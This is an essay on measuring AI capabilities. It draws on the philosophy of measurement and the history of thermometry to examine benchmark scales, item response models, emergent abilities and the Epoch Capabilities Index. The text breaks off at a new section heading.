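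Measures with natural units seem to avoid the problem. As Lewis says, someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. This comparison works because distance and time are measured on ratio scales, and because a track and stopwatch measure speed, which is nearly all that people mean by "fast".

Using natural units doesn't settle whether progress is accelerating. A runner whose 100-metre time falls from 20 seconds to 15 and then to 10 improves by 5 seconds each time. But the runner's average speed rises by 1.7 metres per second and then by 3.3, so the second gain is twice as large. Both descriptions are true, so a claim about acceleration is clear only if it specifies time or speed.

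Natural units also stop helping when the quantity they measure is only one part of what people care about. Running faster makes someone a better footballer, other things being equal, but nobody thinks that doubling a player's speed doubles their ability. Likewise, an AI system's response time and energy use are measured on ratio scales, but doubling the hardware behind a model can make it answer faster without making its answers better.

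An attribute first measured on an ordinal scale can later be measured on a stronger one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* contrasts the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which only ranks minerals by what they can scratch, with later hardness tests that allow ratio scales. A similar advance is possible for AI, but it would require a better measurement procedure, not just more scores of the existing kind.

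### Elo ratings

Chess ratings show what a scale with real intervals can and can't do. In the Elo system, the chance that player A beats player B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(S_B-S_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 Elo points means a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. (If draws are possible, the 64% is an expected score, with a draw worth half a win.) Elo ratings have no true zero, so a player with twice another's rating isn't twice as good. But one can convert them into strengths that do form a ratio scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, on which Elo is based, doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of winning against any opponent.

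Elo ratings predict how often one player will beat another, and results can contradict those predictions. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. In a game with a rock-paper-scissors pattern, C might beat A more often than not, and no set of ratings would fit. Results can also show that the curve used to convert rating differences into win rates is wrong. Lewis recounts that chess ratings originally used a curve based on the normal distribution and switched to the current one because weaker players won more often than the old curve predicted.

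An evaluator can extend this method to AI benchmarks by treating every question as an opponent. The simplest item response model, the Rasch model, does this with essentially the same formula:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty})}}$$

If the questions in the opening example are all equally hard, the gains in log-odds convert to 241 and then 271 Elo points. If the model also fits, the slight speed-up is in the odds of answering these questions correctly.

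It doesn't follow that the system's mathematical ability accelerated. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test has odds of 3 to 2 of answering a question correctly, against 2 to 3 for someone who gets 4 out of 10. The first person's odds are 2.25 times the second's, but few people would say the first person is 2.25 times as good at maths. Elo works for chess because being good at chess is almost the same as winning at chess. Websites that ask users to choose between two models' answers can rate the models in the same way, and the differences between those ratings reflect the odds that users prefer one model's answer to the other's.

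Winning odds also depend on how sensitive the contest is. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who can only detect differences of 50% will hire them about equally often. Alice's lead in "hiring Elo" is large with the first employer and small with the second, though the workers' productivity is the same. A benchmark that is more sensitive to differences between systems can widen the gaps between their scores in the same way.

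Even in chess, the odds of winning can be a poor measure of skill at the highest level. The best chess programs never lose to people, so the ratio of their strength to a human player's, calculated from those odds, would be infinite or nearly so. Against each other, the programs draw so often that tournament organisers start them from unbalanced positions that neither would have reached on its own. This makes the programs easier to rank but changes what the contest measures.

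### Michell's objection to psychometrics

Human testing faced the same problem long before AI. In a classical IQ test, psychologists rank people by their total scores, fit the ranks to a bell curve, and set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal because of this procedure, not because any experiment found that they represent equal amounts of intelligence.

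The psychologist Joel Michell argues that psychometrics assumes its attributes are quantitative without testing whether they are. He thinks it is a factual question whether intelligence has a structure in which differences and ratios exist, and that psychologists should answer it before claiming to measure anything. An ability estimate of 1.3 from a statistical model doesn't settle the question, because the model would return a number on a continuous scale whatever structure intelligence has. The conditions of conjoint measurement provide the sort of test he has asked for. However, he doesn't accept the whole representational theory, and Michell (2020) argues against it from a realist philosophy of number.

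Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied to Michell in *Why Psychometrics Is Not Pathological* (2004). They argued that fitting an item response model does test whether an attribute is quantitative, because that hypothesis is part of the model and the model can fail to fit the data. Scientists can rarely test a hypothesis in isolation, they said, and psychologists shouldn't have to meet a stricter standard.

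This is a good answer to the charge that nobody tests the assumption, but the test may be weak. If two models with different intervals both fit the data, good fit can't show which intervals are right. Lewis reports this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index, where an S-shaped curve and a clipped straight line fit about equally well. The Rasch model is more demanding because it requires all questions to have the same discrimination, but an evaluator who keeps only the questions that fit it has not tested it. Testing it requires new questions, chosen without regard to whether they fit.

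Michell has also pointed out the paradox that removing all the randomness from a test would destroy its interval scale. If every question had a sharp threshold, systems below it would always fail and systems above it would always succeed. A system that passed the ten easiest questions would be better than one that passed nine, but the results wouldn't show by how much, because they would fit any spacing of the thresholds. The intervals in an item response model therefore depend on systems sometimes failing questions they could have solved.

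Lewis suggests in reply that a sharp question isn't necessarily a better measuring instrument, because it gives only a yes or a no, while a question with a gradual curve gives a success rate, which contains more information. This reply works only if the randomness is part of the ability and not just noise. For language models, that depends partly on how the evaluator selects tokens. Always taking the model's most probable next token removes most of the variation between runs, and sampling at random restores it. An interval scale built from repeated attempts at the same questions could therefore depend on how the evaluator runs the model.

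### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

The best-known dispute about AI metrics was over sudden jumps in ability. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which were absent in small language models and appeared in larger ones, often abruptly. If such abilities appear without warning, developers can't predict which ones their next model will have.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. As with tasks that have several objectives, giving credit only for complete answers can make steady progress look sudden. If three models of increasing size got each digit of a five-digit answer right 50%, 80% and 95% of the time, independently, they would get the whole answer right 3%, 33% and 77% of the time. With longer answers, the smaller models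 would stay near zero and the largest would seem to gain the ability all at once. Short tests make this worse, because a model with a 3% success rate would more likely than not get all of 20 questions wrong and appear to have no ability at all.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 models by the number of tokens that would have to change to correct them. The sharp jumps in performance as model size increased then became smooth improvements. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option highest.

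*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text in training instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the prediction error fell below a threshold, and then improved. This happened even with continuous metrics, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain every case of this pattern.

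The jump in complete answers from 3% to 77% is real even if another metric rises smoothly, because it is what matters to a user who needs the whole number. The smoother metric is more useful to a forecaster, because it can show progress while the share of complete answers is still close to zero.

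## Convention and fact in choosing a scale

A metric can be useful even if nobody knows whether equal steps on it represent equal differences in ability. Physicists had the same problem with temperature. After the first thermometers with numerical scales, they took more than a century and a half to develop a scale whose intervals they could justify.

### The coordination problem

A mercury thermometer shows the length of a column of mercury, and its maker assumes that mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. To check this, someone would have to heat mercury in equal steps of temperature and see whether the column grew by equal steps. But measuring equal steps of temperature requires a thermometer that already works. A second mercury thermometer would rely on the same assumption, and an alcohol thermometer would rely on a similar one about alcohol.

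NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of that name, states the problem in general form. We want to know a quantity X but can observe only another quantity Y, so we need a law that gives X as a function of Y. No experiment can reveal that function, because the experimenter would need to know X as well as Y. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls this the problem of coordination, because it concerns connecting a quantity in a theory with a procedure for measuring it. With AI benchmarks, X is ability and Y is the score.

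The choice of liquid made a visible difference. These are the readings of three thermometers that all show 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point, with equal divisions between:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

If a pan warms by 25 degrees every ten minutes on the mercury thermometer, it gains 22, 22, 26 and 30 degrees over successive intervals on the alcohol thermometer, and 5, 21, 31 and 43 on the water thermometer. The order of the readings is the same on all three, but the warming is steady on the mercury thermometer and speeds up on the other two.

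### Mach, Poincaré and Reichenbach

In his 1896 work on heat, the physicist Ernst Mach denied that there is any fact about which liquid expands most evenly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, he held that "equal intervals of temperature" has no definite meaning until scientists choose a standard liquid. That liquid then expands evenly by definition. Mach called such a choice a principle of coordination.

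Henri Poincaré made a similar argument about time in "The Measure of Time" (1898). Nobody can directly compare yesterday's hour with today's, so physicists have to assume that some repeating process always takes the same amount of time. Poincaré thought they chose the process out of an unconscious preference for simple descriptions, not because of any fact about nature.

The logical positivist Hans Reichenbach developed the idea furthest, in 1927. He considered the statement that a measuring rod keeps its length when it is moved. If a force stretched all objects in the same proportion when they were moved, no measurement could detect it, because any second rod would stretch too. Reichenbach concluded that the statement is a rule for using the word "equal", which he called a coordinative definition, and is therefore neither true nor false.

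In the same year, the physicist Percy Bridgman took a more extreme position, operationalism. He held that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it, so a ruler and a timed light pulse strictly speaking measure two different quantities, "length-1" and "length-2". One objection to operationalism is that it makes every measuring procedure automatically reliable. If mathematical ability meant a score on a certain benchmark, errors in the answer key could never make the benchmark mismeasure it. Conventionalists such as Reichenbach avoid this problem because their definitions supply only part of a concept's meaning.

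Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, separates these claims from undisputed conventions, such as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Switching between those scales changes the unit and the zero, but two temperature differences that are equal in Celsius are also equal in Fahrenheit. Replacing mercury with water as the standard changes which differences are equal, and conventionalists claim that this more substantive choice is also a matter of convention.

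Choosing a scale for AI capabilities involves both convention and fact. GPT-5's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number per model, was originally 2.7 and later 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* attributes this to a change in how Epoch set the scale, which is as harmless as a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Converting percentages to log-odds matters more, because it changes the relative sizes of gains and can turn a slowdown into a speed-up.

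### What a convention leaves to experiment

Once scientists choose a standard, they settle the rest by experiment. If mercury is the standard, alcohol expands unevenly by an amount anyone can measure, and the reverse is true if alcohol is the standard. Supporters of the two standards would still predict the same readings on every thermometer, since both accept that a bath at 50 on the mercury scale is at 44 on the alcohol scale. Whether two mercury thermometers give the same reading in that bath is also a matter of fact, and no choice of standard can guarantee that they will.

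Some researchers hoped to choose the standard by experiment too. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc reasoned that mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should produce a temperature halfway between the two. His scale put freezing at 0 and boiling at 80, so the mixture should be at 40.

| Thermometer | Reading when the calculated value is 40 |
|---|---|
| Mercury | 38.6 |
| Olive oil | 37.8 |
| Alcohol | 33.7 |
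| Water | 19.2 |

De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But when he calculated the temperatures of mixtures of hot and cold water, he assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton disagreed and argued in 1808 that the mixtures were really hotter than De Luc had calculated, which would make mercury's error larger than it looked. René-Just Haüy's theory of heat implied that they were cooler than De Luc had calculated, in which case mercury might be exactly right or might even read too high. The same readings supported different conclusions about mercury, depending on the theory of heat.

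This is an example of what philosophers call holism. Pierre Duhem argued that a physics experiment can test a hypothesis only together with the other assumptions needed to derive a prediction. When the prediction fails, a supporter can keep the hypothesis by giving up one of the other assumptions. A supporter of the water thermometer could insist that De Luc's mixture was at 19.2 degrees. Similarly, someone convinced that AI ability is growing steadily could explain any slowdown in scores by saying that each point near the top of the test represents a larger gain in ability. If people can always adjust the scale to save the claim, it is hard to see what factual content the claim has.

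The usual reply is that such adjustments cause complications elsewhere. In De Luc's mixture, the cold water gains the heat that the hot water loses. If the result is 19.2 degrees, the same amount of heat warms the cold water by 19.2 degrees and cools the hot water by 60.8. Water would then need, on average, about three times as much heat per degree in the lower range as in the upper one. Mercury, alcohol and the oils would also need complicated new laws of expansion. Worse, water shrinks as it warms from 0 °C to 4 °C, so a water thermometer would show the same reading for two states that give different readings on other thermometers.

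A poor choice of clock can also complicate physics. If a physicist used her own pulse to define equal times, the planets would slow down by that measure whenever she ran upstairs, and astronomers would have to account for her exercise to predict their motion.

When a scale makes laws awkward, scientists have good reason to reject it, although this doesn't prove that one scale is uniquely true. Realists treat the awkwardness as evidence that the scale is wrong, while conventionalists consider it merely inconvenient. Either way, the objection depends on a theory with many connections, so that a change in one place complicates others. Temperature appears in laws about gases, melting, chemical reactions and engines. AI ability appears in very few established laws, so someone who switches from per cent to log-odds gives up almost nothing. Substantive choices of scale are therefore harder to criticise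 for AI than they were for heat.

### How temperature became measurable

Chang's history of thermometers shows how scientists made progress even though they couldn't solve the coordination problem in advance. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that every workman graduated thermometers by his own standard. Makers needed fixed points, meaning phenomena that always occur at the same temperature. The temperature of boiling water, which seemed a natural choice, turned out to vary. Water can even become hotter than its normal boiling point without boiling, an effect called superheating. The steam above the water had a steadier temperature, so it became the better fixed point.

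Using thermometers to discover that their own fixed points move isn't circular, because the discovery doesn't require equal degrees, or even numbers. If the liquid in a sealed tube stands higher in one pot of boiling water than in another, and the tube behaves consistently otherwise, the two pots are not equally hot. A crude instrument that showed only which of two things was hotter was good enough to improve the fixed points, which then made better instruments possible.

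Henri Victor Regnault tackled the choice of fluid in the 1840s. He dropped De Luc's question of which thermometer was right and asked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, a property that Chang calls comparability. Mercury thermometers did badly at high temperatures because different kinds of glass expand differently:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the mercury thermometers |
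|---|---|---|---|
| 150 °C | 150.4 | 149.8 | 0.6 |
| 250 °C | 253.0 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 350 °C | 360.5 | 354.0 | 6.5 |

Regnault filled air thermometers to different densities, and their readings stayed within about 0.3 °C of each other. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) stresses that this showed air thermometers to be more consistent than their rivals but did not prove them correct.

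The great advantage of this test is that it assumes so little. De Luc needed a theory of heat, while Regnault needed hardly more than what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real property can't have two values in the same situation. Regnault's apparatus was still slightly circular, because he used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes, but the tubes held so little air that an error there could hardly affect the result.

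Regnault's modest assumptions also limited what he could conclude. Several types of thermometer could each be consistent yet disagree with one another, and his test gave no way to choose between them. Thermometers filled with another gas differed from air thermometers by up to 3 °C. He also had not shown that air expands evenly, and according to NYU, his comparisons reached only about 340 °C.

Benchmark makers can run a test like Regnault's by building a second version of a benchmark in the same way and giving both to the same systems. The rebuilt ImageNet of 2019 failed this test because the same systems scored much lower on the new images. Noise in selecting the images turned out to cause most of the drop, much as the glass in mercury thermometers turned out to affect their readings. In both cases, people had not thought of that part of the instrument as doing any measuring.

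William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that didn't depend on air or any other substance. He based it on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. An ideal engine takes heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work and gives the rest to a cold body. On the scale that Thomson adopted in the 1850s, the ratio of the two temperatures equals the ratio of the two amounts of heat:

$$\frac{T_{\text{hot}}}{T_{\text{cold}}} = \frac{Q_{\text{taken in}}}{Q_{\text{given off}}}$$

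If the engine takes in 400 joules and gives off 300, the hot body's temperature is 4/3 of the cold body's. If the cold body is at the melting point of ice, 273 kelvins, the hot body is at 364 kelvins, or about 91 °C. Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson and James Joule measured how real gases depart from ideal behaviour and used the results to correct gas thermometers. The corrections were small for air, which explained why the air thermometer Regnault favoured had worked so well.

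The theory of engines still left Thomson a choice of intervals. His 1848 scale defined a degree so that a given amount of heat would yield the same work in falling through any one degree. In modern terms, that scale is a logarithm of his later one. If a body warms from 200 to 300 to 400 kelvins, the two steps are equal on the later scale, but on the earlier one the second step is about 30% smaller. Neither scale depends on a particular substance. Thomson had good reasons to prefer the later one, but they included continuity with the air thermometer, which it matched much more closely, and the convenience of simpler gas laws.

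### Improvement without a fixed starting point

Chang calls this kind of progress "epistemic iteration". Each stage uses an existing practice that nobody has fully justified to produce something better, which may then correct the original practice. People began with sensations of hot and cold. They trusted early instruments because these mostly agreed with the sensations, and later trusted the instruments over the sensations when the two conflicted. On this view, beliefs and instruments support one another, and none is the foundation for the rest. Chang treats this mainly as an account of how knowledge improves.

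Agreement between measurement methods can be weak evidence, however. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang concludes that each of his critics' methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. Two AI benchmarks that contain the same leaked questions could agree closely and both be wrong.

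Van Fraassen also thinks the circle in the coordination problem is harmless. "What is temperature?" and "What counts as measuring temperature?" cannot be answered separately, but scientists can refine their answers to both together. Physicists today can explain why the old thermometers worked as well as they did, and each change was a reasonable response to a problem that people at the time could recognise. The process looks unjustified only if one demands a starting point free of assumptions.

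Tal uses this work to criticise conventionalism. Mach and Reichenbach treated changing a standard as changing how people use a word, which makes it hard to explain why a new standard is often better than the old one. Timekeeping standards, for example, have improved gradually. The designers of Coordinated Universal Time, the atomic scale that the world's clocks follow, took care to keep it compatible with earlier astronomical time while greatly reducing the uncertainty. They also had to respect tests of whether atomic clocks agree within their stated uncertainties, and convention alone could not have made the clocks pass.

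Several philosophers, including Tal, hold that measurement depends on a model of the measuring process. They distinguish an instrument's indication, such as the height of a mercury column, from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object with an estimate of uncertainty. To infer the outcome from the indication, a scientist has to model how the instrument, the object and the surroundings interact. With a different model, the same indication can support a different outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these philosophers want the model to fit what scientists already know about the quantity, and they want outcomes to agree across instruments, environments and models.

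GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 is an indication in this sense. A claim about how efficiently Astra learns is an outcome, and it requires assumptions about what the harness allowed the model to remember. The two harness scores don't violate the principle of single value, because the model was in a different situation under each harness. Evaluators can already test for agreement across harnesses, but they mostly lack the background knowledge about ability needed to correct for a harness, as a physicist corrects a measuring rod for room temperature.

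Realists accept much of this history but think it doesn't explain why the process succeeds. If quantities had no values apart from our procedures, it would be hard to say what measurement error is or why scientists try to reduce it. Realists also explain the agreement between different methods simply, by saying that the methods respond to the same facts. In *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, Isaac defends a limited version of this position. He argues that successful measurement tells us about stable features of the world that don't depend on our interests, even though it relies on feedback between theory and procedure. Water freezes at a definite point whatever number we give that point. This supports realism about the fixed points of a scale more strongly than realism about the intervals between them.

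### Perrier's programme for AI

Perrier proposes to build a measurement theory for AI from these traditions. He argues that what counts as an AI capability depends on the operations and scales people choose to measure it. Part of this is uncontroversial, since a coding test and a law test measure different skills. But he also writes that what AI is depends empirically on how we choose to measure it, which sounds much closer to Bridgman's view.

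His own position is more realist than that. He adopts what he calls methodological realism, the working hypothesis that AI systems have stable hidden attributes. If a measurement model gives consistent and predictive results, he counts its success as evidence that the attribute is real. The two parts of his view are compatible if the choice of measurement limits what we can learn about a system without determining what the system is like. Still, like the reply to Michell, this evidence supports the existence of some attribute better than it supports particular intervals.

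Perrier's most practical suggestion is that anyone who reports a measurement should declare four things: the objects measured, the numbers used, the rule that connects the two, and the changes of scale that would preserve the meaning. For GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, the objects would be a set of systems, the numbers would run from 0 to 100, and the rule would be the percentage of correct answers. The allowed changes of scale are harder to declare because they depend on the claim. If the claim is only about that percentage, no change is allowed. If it is about mathematical ability, and the score shows only order, any change that keeps the order is allowed, so a claim that progress slowed can be true on one allowed scale and false on another. Declaring the four items would expose this problem but not solve it. Perrier outlines a programme and leaves the fuller theory to later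 work.

Perrier's doubt that AI capability fits a single scale has a parallel in the social sciences. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt use the term "Ballung" concepts for ideas such as poverty, which have so many aspects and such unclear boundaries that any single number loses part of their meaning. They recommend a table of indicators, or different measures for different purposes. General AI capability looks like a Ballung concept, but success at a specified type of programming task may not be one, and could still have a good scale.

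### Is AI measurement like early thermometry?

Lewis considers whether the measurement of AI might develop as the measurement of temperature did. Benchmarks have floors and ceilings, and so do thermometers, since mercury freezes and alcohol boils. AI researchers also have some advantages over psychologists who test people. An AI system doesn't get tired, and an experimenter can reset it or remove parts of it to see what changes. Some regularities in AI resemble laws, such as the smooth fall in a model's error at predicting text as developers use more data and computing power. Lewis wonders whether these regularities could play the part that Carnot's engine played for heat.

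He is doubtful, and gives these reasons:

- People broadly agreed about what was hot and cold before they had thermometers, but they disagree strongly about how capable AI systems are.
- Different fluids gave similar scales with small distortions. Measures of AI follow curves of different shapes: the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen roughly in a straight line, while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially.
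- AI has very few external reference points like freezing and boiling water.
- People design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the instrument changes in response to the thing it measures.

There may also be little time. Temperature took generations, and many people expect AI to transform the world much sooner than that.

The curves' different shapes are less of an obstacle than they appear. Thomson's two scales also differed in shape, but they were related by a logarithm, so he could convert one into the other exactly. Lewis himself describes the Epoch and METR charts as essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis. Different shapes are a problem only if neither theory nor a body of experiments gives a reason to prefer one.

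The shortage of reference points and the dependence of benchmarks on models seem more serious. Thermometer makers could always return to melting ice, which did not change as thermometers improved. An old benchmark can't serve as a fixed reference if its answers have leaked or if every new system scores near 100%. Without a fixed reference, repeated correction may produce a series of benchmarks that each suit the systems of their time, with no way to tell improvement from drift.

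The disagreement about which systems are capable also matters, though it may be more about the word "capable" than about the systems. People who argue over whether a model is "really" capable often agree about which tasks it completes. Early thermometry began from shared judgements that were similarly specific.

### Are there only the measures?

One response is a deflationary view of capability, on which there are scores, indexes and time horizons, and formulas for converting one into another, but no further quantity that they measure well or badly. Some scales would still suit certain purposes better than others, but asking which one shows the true growth of AI capability would be like asking whether mercury or alcohol expands evenly before anyone has chosen a standard.

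Lewis rejects this reading because it treats too many obvious truths as conventions. If only the measures existed, nobody could be wrong to say that doubling a test score means doubling one's mathematical ability. He also gives examples of plainly bad definitions, such as defining the happiness of a childhood by the value of the birthday presents, or musicianship by how fast someone can play the notes. We can recognise these as bad without a precise definition of our own, so the words must have some meaning beyond any particular measure.

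This argument refutes the view that any measure is as good as any other, but it doesn't show that there is one correct set of intervals. A more careful deflationist could say that the way people use "musicianship" rules out defining it as playing speed but leaves many other scales equally acceptable. Physicists were in roughly this position when they had excellent grounds for rejecting the water thermometer but none yet for choosing between mercury and air. Similarly, one can reject a scale of AI capability on which a small update to a chatbot counts as a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to that chatbot, and still have no way to choose between per cent and log-odds.

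For now, Lewis recommends replacing broad questions with specific ones where possible. Someone who asks whether AI is a major threat to computer security can look at the number of incidents, the price of insurance, reported vulnerabilities and the results of hacking tests. None of these is a scale of danger, and people will disagree about how to weigh them. But an insurance premium has a unit that everyone understands, and checking whether it doubled last year doesn't require a theory of capability.

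## Joining different tests into one scale

One test is rarely suitable for comparing AI systems released several years apart. The first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore joins 38 benchmarks into a single scale, and Epoch AI applies the same method in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Psychometricians use a similar method to compare pupils who sat different exams.

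### From odds to a logistic curve

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together. The Rasch model, the simplest of these and a close relative of the Elo formula, follows from the single requirement that a comparison between two systems come out the same whichever question the evaluator picks. If system B's odds of answering one question correctly are three times system A's, they must be three times A's on every other question.

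In log-odds, B then leads A by the same amount, ln 3 or about 1.1, on every question. Now pick any system as a reference and give it an ability of 0. Define the difficulty $D_i$ of question $i$ as the reference system's log-odds on it with the sign reversed, so that harder questions get higher numbers. Every other system $m$ differs from the reference by a constant, which is its ability $C_m$. This gives

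$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = C_m - D_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(C_m-D_i)}} = \sigma(C_m-D_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is the usual symbol for the logistic curve. Psychometricians also call this the one-parameter logistic model, because each question has only one parameter, its difficulty.

Real questions often break the requirement. Some separate strong systems from weak ones sharply, and others hardly do so at all. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each question a discrimination $\alpha_i$ as well:

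$$P = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,(C_m-D_i)\big)$$

The ECI uses this second formula but replaces the question with a whole benchmark and the chance of success with the benchmark score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's current scale.

| | WeirdML (discrimination 0.08) | ARC-AGI (discrimination 0.21) |
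|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

How well a benchmark distinguishes between systems depends largely on how much its questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions of roughly equal difficulty can detect small differences between systems, but only within a narrow range of ability. A thousand questions of widely varying difficulty cover a wider range, but the results at each level are noisier because fewer questions test it.

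### Shared questions and shared systems

When an evaluator analyses two tests separately, their scales are unrelated. Joining the scales, which psychometricians call equating, requires anchors, which are questions that appear in both tests or systems that took both.

Suppose a 2025 test and a 2026 test share two questions, which have difficulties of 0 and 2 on the 2025 scale and −1 and 0 on the 2026 scale. One unit on the newer scale then equals two on the older one, and the conversion is

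$$\text{2025 value} = 2 \times \text{2026 value} + 2$$

A system with an ability of 1.5 on the 2026 scale would have an ability of 5 on the 2025 scale. Evaluators in practice use more than two anchors, because an error in any of them affects the conversion.

Under the Rasch model, the evaluator only has to match the two scales' zero points, usually by making the average difficulty of the anchors equal. Suppose one of five anchor questions leaks between the two tests and appears 2 units easier in the new systems' results. The anchors' average difficulty then falls by 0.4, and every new system's ability comes out 0.4 too high, even for systems that never saw the leaked question. Equating therefore relies on measurement invariance, the condition that systems of equal ability have the same chance of answering each anchor correctly in both years.

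AI benchmarks seldom share questions, so the ECI uses systems as anchors. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI works out the relative difficulty of benchmarks by comparing them wherever the same system has taken more than one. A stored AI model is in one respect a better anchor than a pupil, because it doesn't learn between tests.

A single shared system isn't enough to place two benchmarks on one scale, however. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini, at medium reasoning effort, with an ECI of 142 and scores of 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath. These scores are 2.7 apart in log-odds. The benchmarks' difficulties would be 27 points apart if both had a discrimination of 0.1, but 14 points apart if both had a discrimination of 0.2. To estimate a benchmark's discrimination, an evaluator needs results on it from systems of different abilities.

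### An example with three systems

Test X has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. System A scores 27% on it and system B scores 50%, so their abilities are −1 and 0. On a harder test Y, B scores 12% and a newer system C scores 50%. A has not taken Y and C has not taken X, so B is the only anchor linking the two tests.

B's score of 12% on Y is about −2 in log-odds. C's score of 50% means that C's ability equals Y's difficulty. C is therefore about 2 units above B if Y's discrimination is 1, but only about 1 unit above B if that discrimination is 2.

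| Y's discrimination | Y's difficulty | Step from A to B | Step from B to C | Prediction for A on Y | Prediction for C on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4.7% | 88% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8% | 73% |

Both rows fit all four known scores exactly. If the three systems came out a year apart, the first row implies that the rate of progress doubled, and the second implies that it stayed constant.

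Running A on test Y could distinguish between the two rows if the test had enough questions. With 100 questions, A should get about five right under one row and about two under the other. The evaluator would learn almost nothing from three correct answers, because that result has a probability of about 16% under either row. With 1,000 questions, the predictions would be 47 and 18, and the result would nearly always be enough to tell them apart.

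Running C on the older test X is much more informative because the predictions are 15 points apart, a gap that 100 questions would usually be enough to detect. This is a good reason to keep running new systems on old tests that they haven't yet saturated. But if X's answers had leaked, C might score 88% from memory, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that progress had doubled.

### Building the Epoch Capabilities Index

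Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on their 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table. Some scores came from Epoch's own evaluations, which use consistent setups, and the rest from outside sources whose harnesses often varied. If a model had results under several settings, the researchers used the highest. They dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

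To fit the formula, a computer starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every discrimination at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A mild penalty on large values keeps the estimates from becoming extreme where there is little data. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, isn't sure this penalty is a good idea, because it reduces noise by biasing the estimates, which are the whole purpose of the index.

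Even a perfect fit would not determine the scale's zero or unit. If a system has ability 2 and a benchmark has difficulty 1 and discrimination 1, the formula gives $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. Doubling the ability and the difficulty while halving the discrimination gives the same result, and so does adding 100 to both the ability and the difficulty. To set the zero and the unit, Ho and colleagues fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its discrimination at 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.6. Fixing other benchmarks instead changed the estimates very little.

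Epoch's published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the forum discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reader asked how Epoch would update the scale once current benchmarks were saturated. Epoch replied that it would try to keep those two values as it added benchmarks, and that the index still includes old benchmarks such as GSM8K and WinoGrande. Fixing two values keeps the numbers familiar, but new results can still move every other system relative to those two.

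*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) announced a change in how Epoch fits the index. The formula is the same, but the newer method produces a range of plausible values for each system and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. A system now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its exact position. Epoch fixes the values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so these two have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other system describes its position relative to them. The intervals also don't include uncertainty about whether the logistic curve is right.

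### How well one number predicts the scores

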